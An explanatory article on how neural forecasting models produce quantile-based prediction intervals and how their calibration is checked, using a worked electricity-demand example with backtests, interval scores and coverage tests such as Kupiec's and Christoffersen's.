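# Quantile Prediction Intervals and Operator Trust in Machine-Learning Forecasts

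## What is a quantile-based prediction interval, and how does a neural forecaster produce one?

A quantile-based prediction interval is a range between two predicted quantiles that should contain a future value a stated share of the time. Forecasting software for electricity demand, retail sales, server load and weather often draws it as a shaded band around a central line. The statistical method dates from the 1970s, but large neural forecasters that output the edges of the band directly have been the usual design only since about 2024.

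Suppose a dispatcher at a small electricity company sees a central forecast of 92 megawatts (MW) for demand at 18:00 tomorrow, with a band labelled "80%" from 85 to 100 MW. The lower edge is the forecast 0.1 quantile, the value below which demand should fall one time in ten. The upper edge is the 0.9 quantile, below which demand should fall nine times in ten. Over many such forecasts, about eight outcomes in ten should therefore land inside the band, one above it and one below. A single outcome, whether 103 MW or exactly 92 MW, is little evidence of whether the band is accurate. Even a perfect 80% band misses, on average, nearly five of the 24 hourly values in a day.

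The 80% is the band's nominal coverage, the share of outcomes it should contain. Empirical coverage is the share it did contain, counted afterward. A forecaster is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and sharp when its intervals are narrow. The dispatcher could get 80% coverage without a model by using the range that held the middle 80% of last year's evening loads, but that range would be the same in January and July and too wide to plan with. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to secure calibration first and then prefer the sharper forecast, because a sharp but poorly calibrated forecast is overconfident.

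A prediction interval is a range for a single future value, but people often confuse it with a confidence interval for a mean. Suppose evening demand varies around its average in a rough bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 MW, and the company has records of 400 comparable evenings. An 80% confidence interval for the average evening extends about 0.4 MW either side of the estimate, and more records would narrow it further. An 80% prediction interval for tomorrow evening extends nearly 8 MW either side, and more records would barely narrow it, because single evenings differ by that much. A dispatcher who mistook the confidence interval for a prediction interval would hold far too little reserve. Specialists mix up the names too. *Forecasting Local Ionospheric Parameters Using Transformers* (Alford-Lago, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) presents LIFT, a forecaster for properties of the upper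 atmosphere that affect long-range radio. LIFT's 90% band runs from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile of the future value, so it is a prediction interval, but the paper calls it a confidence interval throughout.

Tomorrow's demand is uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, caused by things like clouds, football matches and thousands of separate decisions about when to cook. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more or better data could reduce, for example about a cold store that opened last week and is missing from the training data. Quantile outputs mainly express aleatoric uncertainty. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes learned quantiles as a way to estimate "data uncertainty", meaning how far the true value may stray from the prediction given the inputs. A network learns this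 from the scatter of past outcomes. Nothing in ordinary training makes the interval wider because the present situation is unfamiliar.

### The pinball loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a score for how badly each forecast missed. Squared error leads to forecasts of the mean. To get a quantile, developers use the pinball loss (or quantile loss), which charges different prices for misses above and below the forecast. For a quantile level q, a forecast ŷ and an outcome y:

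- if y is at or above ŷ, the loss is q × (y − ŷ)
- if y is below ŷ, the loss is (1 − q) × (ŷ − y)

At the upper edge of the dispatcher's interval, q is 0.9. If the forecast there is 100 MW, an outcome of 110 MW gives a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while an outcome of 90 MW gives a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Because forecasting too low is penalized nine times as heavily as forecasting too high by the same amount, training pushes the forecast up until outcomes above it are rare.

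Minimizing the average quantile loss at level 0.9 moves the forecast to the 0.9 quantile. Raising the forecast by 1 MW reduces the loss by 0.9 for every outcome above it and increases the loss by 0.1 for every outcome below it. If the forecast is 100 MW and 20% of outcomes lie above it, raising it changes the average loss by −0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.10, so a higher forecast is better. If only 5% lie above, the change is −0.045 + 0.095 = +0.05, so the forecast is already too high. The two effects cancel when 10% of outcomes lie above the forecast and 90% below, which is the definition of the 0.9 quantile. At level 0.1 the two weights swap, and the same reasoning gives the lower edge of the interval. At level 0.5 the weights are equal, and the forecast settles on the median.

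*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026), a report on forecasting models from the monitoring company Datadog, gives the slope of the loss used in training. The slope is −q whenever the outcome lies above the forecast and 1 − q whenever it lies below, regardless of the distance. An evening at 101 MW and an evening at 180 MW therefore pull the upper edge upward with the same force. This makes the method robust to extreme values, but it also means that the trained edge reflects how often demand exceeds it and not by how much.

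The balancing argument assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, the fitted quantile has estimation errors, and Bai and colleagues proved that these do not cancel out. In the simple case they analysed, where the true quantile is a linear function of the inputs and the data contain ten observations for every parameter, a nominal 0.9 quantile lies above only about 86% of new outcomes. They trace the shortfall to errors in the estimated coefficients, which always reduce coverage. Epistemic uncertainty thus does affect the band, but in an unhelpful direction, because a model with less data per parameter leaves out more of the real outcomes.

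### From linear regression to quantile heads

Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978, modelling each quantile as a linear function of the explanatory variables. The loss function also works for nonlinear models, so any model trained by gradient descent can use it. By 2000, James Taylor had used a neural network to estimate the quantiles of financial returns over several periods. In *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (2017), Ruofeng Wen and colleagues proposed a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step and outputs several quantiles for each of several future times. They left the question of how values at those times vary together to later work, and it is still a weak point of quantile forecasts.

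Developers pretrain time-series foundation models on many kinds of series and then apply them to new ones without retraining. Most of these models did not originally forecast quantiles. Of the 53 entries in a survey by Perez-Diaz and colleagues, which covers models published between 2017 and October 2025, 28 give a single number per future step and only seven give quantiles. Leading models have since shifted toward quantiles. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) compares nine prominent models, six of which train on the quantile loss, five on it alone and one in combination with another term. Khwaja and colleagues now call quantile outputs standard among leading models. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) introduces a model family from November 2026 that still uses nine quantile levels and an averaged pinball loss.

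Chronos-2, a 120-million-parameter model from Amazon, produces quantile forecasts in several steps (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026). It first rescales the history using its own statistics, so that data from a village and a city are on a similar scale. It then cuts the series into short consecutive stretches called patches, turns each one into a vector, and adds blank patches, marked as unknown, for the hours to be forecast. Layers of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, pass information between patches and between related series. A small network called the quantile head then converts the vectors for the blank patches into a grid of numbers, one for each future step and quantile level. Finally, the model reverses the scaling to convert these numbers back to megawatts.

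With nine levels and 24 hours, the grid holds 216 numbers. The dispatcher's chart takes its line from the 0.5 row and the edges of its band from the 0.1 and 0.9 rows. Training minimizes the pinball loss averaged over the whole grid, so the network learns all nine levels together.

LIFT uses the same technique in a much smaller model, with about 370,000 parameters. A plain linear model takes 72 hours of measurements and forecasts the next 24. A small transformer then predicts seven quantiles of the linear model's error, and adding these to the linear forecast gives the band. Because the transformer also receives solar and geomagnetic indices, the band can widen or narrow with conditions.

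### Distributions and sampled paths

Before quantile heads became standard, many probabilistic forecasters used a parametric head, which outputs the parameters of a distribution the developers chose in advance. For a normal distribution, these are the mean and standard deviation, and the edges of an 80% band lie 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The appeal is that these two numbers determine every quantile, including the one-in-a-thousand level.

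Predicting a distribution's parameters requires assuming its shape. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it fits poorly when a quantity is usually low but occasionally spikes. Alford-Lago and colleagues rejected a normal distribution for LIFT for this reason, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues doubt that any one family can suit a foundation model, which has to forecast series of every kind. Some developers tried mixtures. The first version of Moirai, a Salesforce model, combined four families, and the first Toto used a mixture of Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal. Both teams later switched to quantiles. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mixture worked less well in practice and complicated training. Khwaja and colleagues found that Toto's mixture was numerically unstable as the model grew.

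A quantile head needs no assumption about shape, and can put the upper edge further from the median than the lower one.

The remaining option is to generate whole possible futures. The original Chronos did this the way a language model generates text, and *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) describes the steps. The model divides each value by the average absolute value of the history and assigns the result to one of a fixed set of bins. It predicts a probability for every bin at the next step, draws one bin according to those probabilities, appends it to the history and repeats. Each run produces one path, and after a few hundred runs the 10th and 90th percentiles of the paths at 18:00 form an 80% band. By default, the bins limit forecasts to about 15 times the average absolute value of the history, and Laglil and colleagues consider this fixed range a handicap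 for series with strong trends.

Paths are slow to generate, but they can be used to estimate probabilities that bands cannot determine. Suppose the dispatcher's line has a limit of 100 MW, and demand has a 10% chance of exceeding it at 18:00 and a 10% chance at 19:00. The chance of exceeding it at least once is 10% if high demand at 18:00 always persists to 19:00, 19% if the two hours are independent, and 20% if the excesses never coincide. The quantiles for each hour are the same in all three cases. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that forecasts made separately for each step do not determine the probability of any event that depends on the path.

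Because of the same gap, people can misread an 80% band as a range that tomorrow's whole curve will stay inside four days in five. If hours were independent, a band with exactly 80% coverage at each hour would contain a whole 24-hour day less than once in 200 days. Real hours tend to move together, which raises that figure, but the band doesn't show by how much.

Amazon's developers accepted this loss in Chronos-Bolt, the successor to Chronos, and then in Chronos-2, both of which output quantiles. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that the developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts after the change.

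### Crossed quantiles and the missing tails

The standard loss applies a separate pinball loss to each hour and quantile level, so it doesn't force the nine numbers the network produces for each hour to be in order. On some inputs they come out in the wrong order, say 97 MW for the 0.8 quantile and 96 MW for the 0.9 quantile. This would mean that 80% of outcomes fall below 97 MW while 90% fall below 96 MW, which is impossible. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) notes that such a set may not define a valid distribution. Neighbouring levels are the most likely to cross because they are closest together.

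The usual fix is to sort the quantiles. Khwaja and colleagues put each step's nine numbers in ascending order when the model runs, so that 96 becomes the 0.8 quantile and 97 the 0.9. Sorting takes little compute and removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show which of the two numbers was off. Other designs make crossing impossible. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) derives all the quantiles from the slope of a single convex function, which never falls as the level rises. The method also models how future steps depend on one another, which ordinary quantile heads do not.

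A more important limit for operators is the choice of quantile levels. Toto 2.0, Moirai 2.0 and many other models output only the deciles from 0.1 to 0.9, so their widest available band has a nominal coverage of 80%. Operators can interpolate narrower bands. A 70% band, for example, needs the 0.15 and 0.85 quantiles, which lie between trained levels. A 90% band needs the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, which lie outside the trained range, so any values for them are guesses about the shape of tails the model never learned. Perez-Diaz and colleagues regard such extrapolation as unreliable without retraining.

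The dispatcher can therefore see that one evening in ten is forecast to exceed 100 MW, but not by how much. The amount of reserve to buy often depends on whether those evenings reach 102 MW or 140 MW.

Training on more extreme quantile levels lets a forecaster produce wider intervals. LIFT's seven levels include 0.05 and 0.95, which give a 90% band. The first report on Amazon's newer model, *Chronos-2* (2025), lists 21 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, enough for a 98% band, compared with the nine common in pretrained models. The extreme levels are meant for rare events and for uses such as anomaly detection. They are harder to learn, however, because few outcomes fall beyond them, only about one in a hundred for the 0.99 quantile.

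### Forecasts longer than one pass

A network forecasts a limited number of future steps each time it runs. For Chronos-Bolt the number is 64, according to Adler and colleagues in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). With hourly data, 64 steps cover less than three days, so a forecast for the coming week takes three passes. Traditionally, the model predicts the first block of steps, treats that prediction as observed data, and predicts the next block from there. Errors in early blocks feed into later ones.

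Rolling is awkward for quantiles because the model outputs nine numbers for each future hour but takes only one per hour as input. The simple choice is to feed back the median, but Liu and colleagues object that this discards information about uncertainty. The model then computes the second block from forecast medians as if they were observed values. In principle, the band should narrow abruptly to its one-step width where the second block begins, as if the dispatcher already knew Wednesday's demand when forecasting Thursday's.

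Moirai 2.0 handles the problem by branching:

1. The model predicts nine quantiles for the next step.
2. It makes nine copies of the history and appends a different one of the nine values to each.
3. From every copy it predicts nine quantiles for the following step, which gives 81 candidate values.
4. It takes the nine deciles of those 81 candidates as its forecast for that step, and repeats.

Liu and colleagues describe the procedure for single steps, but the actual model produces several patches at a time and so needs fewer rounds. Each round takes its deciles from one pool of candidates, so the deciles cannot cross.

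The method recovers only part of the lost spread. Suppose demand changes each hour by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 MW, and the model predicts the distribution one hour ahead exactly. The correct 80% band is ±1.28 MW after one hour and ±1.81 MW after two. At the second hour, feeding back the median gives ±1.28 MW again, and the 81 candidates give roughly ±1.4 MW. The band is still too narrow because the nine deciles include nothing beyond the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, so the branches leave out the extreme first-hour values that would widen the second-hour band.

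Several recent designs avoid rolling where possible. *Xihe* (2025) describes a model with a separate output head for each of several horizons, the longest of which covers the whole forecast at once. Chronos-2 fills in its blank patches simultaneously, up to 1,024 steps ahead, or about six weeks of hourly values. TiRex, a recurrent model, treats future patches as missing data. Khwaja and colleagues adapted its scheme for Toto 2.0 by blanking out random stretches of a series in training, so that the network learns to predict many patches at once. On synthetic series, they found single-pass forecasts generally stable to about 768 steps. For longer horizons, they offer a mode that forecasts block by block and, after each block, adds the median to the history as if it had been observed.

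## How are the intervals checked against held-out data?

Developers test an interval's coverage on data the model has never seen, because they can't judge coverage from how the interval looks on a chart. In this test, called a backtest, they replay a past period, collect the forecasts the model would have issued at the time, and count how often the actual values fell inside the interval. They can easily count the wrong thing or conclude too much from a small sample.

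### Replaying the past

A backtest has four steps:

1. Split the record by time. Data before a chosen date serve for training and for choosing settings, and data after it are held out for the check.
2. Pick a forecast origin, the moment from which the model looks ahead. Give the model only what people knew at that moment, and store its quantiles for every future step.
3. Move the origin forward and repeat until the record ends.
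4. Compare each stored quantile with the value that later occurred. Mark whether the outcome fell at or below the quantile, and whether it fell inside each band.

The data has to be split chronologically because values close together in time are similar. If the dispatcher's company held out random hours instead, the model could train on demand at 17:00 and 19:00 and then "forecast" 18:00 on the same day, which is far easier than forecasting tomorrow's demand.

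Future information can also leak through the inputs. Demand depends on temperature, and a backtest that supplies the recorded temperature for each future hour gives the model a perfect weather forecast. The errors then look smaller than they will be in use. A fair backtest supplies the weather forecasts that were available at each origin. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of pretrained forecasters, separates inputs known in advance, such as planned promotions, from inputs observed only up to the origin.

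In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler and colleagues compared five foundation models with two older methods. They split the hourly counts of online reviews at the end of January 2020. Each foundation model used the previous 512 hours to forecast the next 64, and then the forecast origin moved forward one, four or eight steps, depending on the length of the series. The team refitted ARIMA, a classical statistical model, before every forecast, but trained the neural network N-BEATS only once per dataset. A company running its own backtest should copy the refitting schedule it will use in practice, since a model refitted every night may do better than one refitted every year.

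### Coverage by band, by quantile and by horizon

The table shows ten invented day-ahead forecasts of the dispatcher's 18:00 demand, in megawatts. The quantiles give a 40% band, from the 0.3 to the 0.7 quantile, as well as the 80% band.

| Evening | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Demand | 80% band | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 85 | 89 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 91 | inside | 15 |
| Tue | 84 | 88 | 91 | 94 | 99 | 97 | inside | 15 |
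| Wed | 86 | 90 | 93 | 96 | 101 | 103 | above | 15 |
| Thu | 83 | 87 | 90 | 93 | 97 | 85 | inside | 14 |
| Fri | 82 | 86 | 89 | 92 | 96 | 91 | inside | 14 |
| Sat | 75 | 78 | 80 | 82 | 86 | 79 | inside | 11 |
| Sun | 73 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 84 | 79 | inside | 11 |
| Mon | 86 | 90 | 93 | 97 | 102 | 99 | inside | 16 |
| Tue | 87 | 91 | 94 | 98 | 103 | 108 | above | 16 |
| Wed | 84 | 89 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 88 | inside | 16 |

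Eight of the ten outcomes lie inside the 80% band and four lie inside the 40% band, so both bands match their nominal coverage exactly. However, all five quantiles are too low. The numbers of outcomes at or below them are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, compared with the 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 expected from a calibrated forecaster. The 80% band still has the right coverage because two outcomes lie above it and none below, instead of the expected one on each side.

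The dispatcher would care about this because reserve is meant to cover demand above the band, and demand rose above it twice when the forecast implied once. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) defines calibration for both sides of a band. If a share α of outcomes should fall outside the band, α/2 should fall below it and α/2 above it.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Norway's grid operator, Statnett, has described how it checked a model that forecasts electricity consumption two hours ahead in 24 five-minute steps. Its analysts tabulated the share of outcomes below each of four quantiles, for every step in each of the country's five bidding zones. At the last step in one zone, 7.5% of outcomes fell below the 0.05 quantile and 98.5% below the 0.95 quantile. The 90% band between them held 91% of outcomes, close to its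 target, but consumption fell below the band five times as often as it rose above it, because both edges were too high. The analysts then drew a heatmap of the absolute gap between each share and its target, which shows the size of each error but not its direction.

Statnett's table also shows why outcomes should be counted separately for each horizon. At the first step in that zone, the two shares were 5.7% and 95.9%, much closer to their targets. If a band covers 90% of outcomes one hour ahead and 70% a day ahead, a figure pooled over all horizons may be near 80% and look right.

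Meyer and colleagues report coverage both pooled over all forecast steps, which gives more weight to datasets with more steps, and as a plain average over datasets. They check the five quantile levels that their network learns and also the levels that their software interpolates or extends. They found that when a user requested the 0.99 quantile, the software returned the 0.9 quantile, and only 89.3% of outcomes fell below it.

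### Reliability diagrams and histograms

With many quantile levels, a reliability diagram is easier to read than a list of counts. It shows the nominal level on the horizontal axis and the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. *Parity Calibration* (Chung, Rumack and Gupta, 2023) plots 100 evenly spaced levels this way.

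The way the curve departs from the diagonal indicates what is wrong with the forecasts. If the bands are too narrow, the low quantiles are too high and the high quantiles too low, so the curve runs above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. If the bands are too wide, the pattern reverses. The line for the ten evenings is parallel to the diagonal and 0.1 below it, which means the forecasts are too low throughout.

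Some diagrams instead plot nominal against empirical coverage for whole bands. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes software that draws both kinds of diagram. In the band version, the points for the ten evenings sit exactly on the diagonal at 40% and 80%, so the bias is not visible. Anyone who shows the band version should show the quantile version too.

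The probability integral transform (PIT) histogram presents the same information in another form. The PIT value of an outcome is the probability that the forecast assigned to values at or below it, so demand equal to the forecast 0.9 quantile has a PIT value of 0.9. If the forecaster is calibrated, one outcome in ten should have a PIT value between 0 and 0.1, one in ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, which makes the histogram flat. Nine forecast deciles do not give exact PIT values, but they are enough to place each outcome in one of the histogram's ten bars.

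Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to read the histogram's shape. A U shape often means the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the extremes. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope or triangle means they are biased. The coverage of a band is the total height of the bars inside it, so with ten bars the middle eight give the coverage of the 80% band.

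They applied this to 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90% band from one method, a standard autoregressive model, covered 90.4% of outcomes, so it would pass any check of that band alone. But the method's histogram had a hump, and its 50% band covered 55.6% of outcomes.

A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for good forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues simulated several poor forecasters whose errors in different situations cancelled out, leaving their histograms almost perfectly flat.

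### Calibration error as a single number

To compare many models, researchers condense the diagram into one figure. Let c(q) be the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile of level q, and let C(s) be the empirical coverage of the band with nominal coverage s. Adler and colleagues use two measures:

- Probabilistic calibration error (PCE) = the average of |q − c(q)| over all quantile levels
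- Centered calibration error (CCE) = the average of s − C(s) over all bands

PCE measures how far the points in the reliability diagram lie above or below the diagonal. With the nine deciles it runs from 0 to 0.5, reaching 0.5 when every outcome lies above all the quantiles or below all of them. As a loose guide, Adler and colleagues treat forecasts with a PCE below 0.05 as much better calibrated than those above 0.15.

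A positive CCE means the bands contain too few outcomes, so the forecaster is overconfident, and a negative CCE means they contain too many. Bosse and colleagues' software subtracts in the opposite order, so readers should check the convention before interpreting the sign.

For the ten evenings, c(q) falls short of q by 0.1 at all five levels:

PCE = (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.10

CCE = [(0.4 − 0.4) + (0.8 − 0.8)] / 2 = 0

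The CCE can thus be zero even when every quantile is wrong. It can also be zero when one band is too wide and another too narrow, because the signed errors cancel.

PCE has a different weakness. It averages absolute values, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores above zero on a finite sample. On ten independent evenings and these five levels, such a forecaster would have an average PCE of about 0.10, the same as the value just computed, so ten evenings cannot show that the dispatcher's forecasts are biased. With 500 independent forecasts and nine deciles, this average falls to about 0.015.

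### The interval score

Neither measure takes account of width, so the fixed range built from last year's loads could do well on both. The usual way to reward narrow bands as well is the interval score, also called the Winkler score after the statistician Robert Winkler. For a band from l to u that should miss a share α of outcomes, and an outcome y, lower is better:

- if y is inside the band, the score is the width, u − l
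- if y is below the band, the score is (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y)
- if y is above the band, the score is (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u)

For an 80% band, α is 0.2, so each megawatt outside the band adds 10 to the score. On the first Wednesday, the band was 15 MW wide and demand exceeded it by 2 MW, so the score is 15 + 20 = 35. On the second Tuesday, the band was 16 MW wide and demand was 5 MW outside it, so the score is 16 + 50 = 66. On the other eight evenings, demand stayed inside the band, so the score is the band's width. The average score over the ten evenings is 21.3, with 14.3 from width and 7.0 from misses.

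Allen and colleagues write the score as 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two edges. For the first Wednesday, the loss is 0.1 × (103 − 86) = 1.7 at the lower edge and 0.9 × (103 − 101) = 1.8 at the upper edge. Here 2/α is 10, so the score is again 35.

The interval score reflects the bias in the table, unlike the band's coverage. If the company had raised both edges by 3 MW every evening, the band would still have contained eight outcomes in ten at the same width. But it would have had one small miss on each side, and the average score would have been 17.3.

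### Why a good score does not prove calibration

The interval score is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true quantiles, so it is suitable for ranking forecasters. It is much weaker evidence that any one of them is calibrated, because a forecaster with accurate, narrow predictions can score well despite considerable miscalibration.

Suppose that evening demand over the year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and that a model's forecasts reduce the error to a standard deviation of 6 MW. An overconfident version of the model sets its band as if the error were 4 MW. The expected results for an 80% band are:

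| Band | Width (MW) | Empirical coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same range every evening | 25.6 | 80% | 35.1 |
| Model with correct spread | 15.4 | 80% | 21.1 |
| Overconfident model | 10.3 | 61% | 23.3 |

The overconfident model's intervals miss the outcome on nearly four evenings in ten, yet it scores far better than the perfectly calibrated fixed range. The model with the correct spread scores better still, but only by about a tenth, and someone who saw only the score of 23.3 would have no reason to suspect a problem.

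Weighted quantile loss (WQL) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combine the same components. WQL adds up pinball losses over many quantile levels and divides by the total size of the outcomes, so that large and small series are comparable. CRPS scores a whole forecast distribution. It is the integral over x of (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])², where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value at or below x, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 when x is at or above the outcome y and 0 otherwise. When the forecast is a single number, CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so accuracy is part of the score.

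Benchmarks often report WQL under the name CRPS. GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark for pretrained forecasters, averages the loss over nine deciles and divides it by the loss of a naive forecast that repeats the last season, as Meyer and colleagues describe. A score of 0.47 therefore means that the model's loss was roughly 47% of the naive forecast's. Readers cannot calculate from this score how often the 80% interval contained the actual value.

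A less well calibrated forecast can also get a better score outside invented examples. In the wind-speed study by Gneiting and colleagues, forecasts made by adding recent errors to the latest observation had a flat PIT histogram. The autoregressive model's histogram had a hump, so it was less well calibrated, yet its CRPS was better (1.12 against 1.20 metres per second). In *Beyond Pinball Loss*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) prove that for any finite dataset and any model with perfect average calibration on it, another model exists with a lower pinball loss at every quantile level and worse calibration. When they trained a network on synthetic data, its loss on test data kept falling while its calibration on the same data got worse, and its bands ended up narrower than the true noise. Adler and colleagues later met the problem in real glucose readings, where WQL ranked a poorly calibrated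 model first.

It is possible to separate the ingredients. Allen and colleagues split the average interval score into three terms:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of one fixed band built from the overall distribution of outcomes. Discrimination is how much the information in the forecasts could improve on that band. Miscalibration is how much the score would fall if the forecasts' systematic errors were corrected. Only miscalibration bears on whether operators can take the stated percentage at face value. For a quick check, reporting each quantile's coverage beside the score gives most of the same information.

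### How much data is enough?

Empirical coverage is an estimate and has a sampling error. If a band truly covers a share p of outcomes, and the backtest contains n independent forecasts, the standard error of the empirical coverage is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a 90% band and 500 forecasts:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would show coverage between about 87.4% and 92.6% in 19 out of 20 such backtests. Observed coverage of 85% is therefore cause for concern, but 88% is not.

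The formula assumes that each forecast is independent evidence, which is rarely true in a time series. If an unexpected cold front pushes demand above the band at 14:00, demand will probably still be above it at 15:00, so six misses in one afternoon may have a single cause. Suppose the correlation between one hour's miss and the next is 0.82 and fades steadily as the hours get further apart. Then 500 consecutive hours, or about three weeks, contain about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 4.2 points. The 19-in-20 range becomes roughly 82% to 98%, which is too wide to tell a good 90% band from a mediocre one.

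Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Gneiting and colleagues note that for forecasts k steps ahead, even an ideal forecaster's PIT values can be related when they are up to k − 1 steps apart. The forecaster issues these forecasts before seeing the outcomes in between, so one surprise can affect them all. Overlapping forecasts also reuse the same outcomes. Adler and colleagues list 360,490 forecasts for the review data, but consecutive forecasts started at most eight steps apart and each covered 64 steps, so the typical outcome appears in at least eight forecasts.

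A practical remedy is to compute coverage separately for each week and estimate the standard error from how much the weekly figures vary. This needs many weeks of data, so a long test period is better.

Checking extreme quantiles takes even more data. Among 500 independent outcomes, only about five should exceed an accurate 0.99 quantile, and any count from one to nine is within normal sampling variation. A forecaster whose true exceedance rate is 2% instead of the stated 1% could easily pass.

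### Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests

Formal tests of coverage come largely from banking. From 1998, US regulators required banks with substantial trading activity to hold capital according to their value-at-risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. Value-at-risk is a forecast quantile, so regulators faced the same question as the dispatcher. In this literature, a "hit" is a loss beyond the forecast, which corresponds to a miss for a prediction interval.

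Paul Kupiec's 1995 test asks whether the number of misses is compatible with the nominal rate. If a band should miss a share p of outcomes, and it missed x out of n, a share m = x/n, the test statistic is:

LR = 2 × [x ln(m/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − m)/(1 − p))]

The likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) is zero when the observed miss rate equals the nominal rate and grows as the two diverge. If coverage is correct and the misses are independent, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. If a 90% band missed 65 of 500 outcomes, or 13%, LR would be about 4.6, and the test would reject the band at the 5% level.

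That conclusion assumes that the misses are independent. If the 500 forecasts carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, a miss rate of 13% is well within one standard error of 10%, and Kupiec's test would reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster about half the time. With few data, the test often fails to detect real miscalibration. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, cites Kupiec's calculation for a bank that reports its 3% value-at-risk when it should report the 1% figure. The test detects this only 65% of the time with one year of daily data, and about 90% of the time with two years.

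Kupiec's test also ignores the order of the misses. Fifty misses in 500 forecasts give the same statistic whether they are spread out or all fall in one bad week. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, argued that correct overall coverage was too weak a requirement, especially when volatility changes over time. His Markov test, as Campbell describes it, compares the miss rate of forecasts that follow a miss with the miss rate of those that follow a success. If the intervals adapt properly, the two rates should be equal.

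Suppose a 90% band missed 50 of 500 outcomes, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. After a miss, the next forecast also missed 20 times out of 50, or 40%. After a success, the next forecast missed 30 times out of 449, or 7%. A likelihood-ratio test of whether these two rates are equal gives a statistic of about 37, far above the 3.84 threshold. The band's coverage is right on average, but an operator who has just seen a miss should expect another with 40% probability, not 10%.

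Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with a threshold of 5.99. The joint test catches more faults than the coverage test, but still not many in a short record. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) simulated 250-day records and applied both tests to seven inaccurate models. The coverage test rejected a model that took its quantile from the previous 500 days of returns in 23% of simulations, and the joint test rejected it in 33%. For a model with volatility estimates close to the true ones, the rates were 5% and 7%, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. Passing either test on a record this short is therefore weak evidence of calibration.

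The Markov test has a further problem with day-ahead forecasts of every hour, because even an ideal forecaster's misses are expected to cluster. Keeping one forecast per day, such as the one for 18:00 tomorrow issued after today's peak, makes the test cleaner because each outcome is known before the next forecast is issued. The test also compares only neighbouring forecasts, so it can overlook misses that recur further apart, for example every Monday. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal calibration tests in most applied settings because forecasts are so often correlated. The tests can still flag problems, but passing them does not show that the intervals are well calibrated.

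### Why tuning data cannot serve for the check

The 3 MW correction to the dispatcher's band improved its score from 21.3 to 17.3, but the company could only have chosen it after seeing the outcomes of the ten evenings. Those evenings therefore cannot show how well the corrected band will do next week. The same applies to any data that influenced the forecaster.

Training data can't reliably show whether a quantile model's intervals are calibrated, because the pinball loss makes the model look roughly calibrated on those data almost by construction. The under-coverage that Bai and colleagues proved shows up only on new outcomes.

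Using the held-out data to choose settings biases the check in a subtler way. Suppose a team compares 20 versions of a model on 100 independent outcomes, and every version's 80% band really covers 75%. Each version has about a 15% chance of showing 80% or more by luck. If the versions' errors were unrelated, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one did so, and the team would naturally pick it. Real versions share much of their error, which lowers that chance, but the selection still favours the luckiest version.

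Developers divide the record into three consecutive periods for training, tuning and a final check that they run once. Conformal prediction and other methods that adjust band widths using past errors count as tuning, so developers cannot verify a width with the same outcomes they used to set it.

Foundation models make the separation harder to guarantee, because the held-out data may already be in the pretraining collection. Adler and colleagues believe that their test datasets were new to all five foundation models, except for a retail sales dataset that two of the models had seen. If a model's developers declare that a test dataset was in its pretraining data, the benchmark fev-bench replaces the model's result on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt. Meyer and colleagues declared eight such tasks for their smaller model, and the substitutions lowered its overall skill score from 42.9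 to 42.2.

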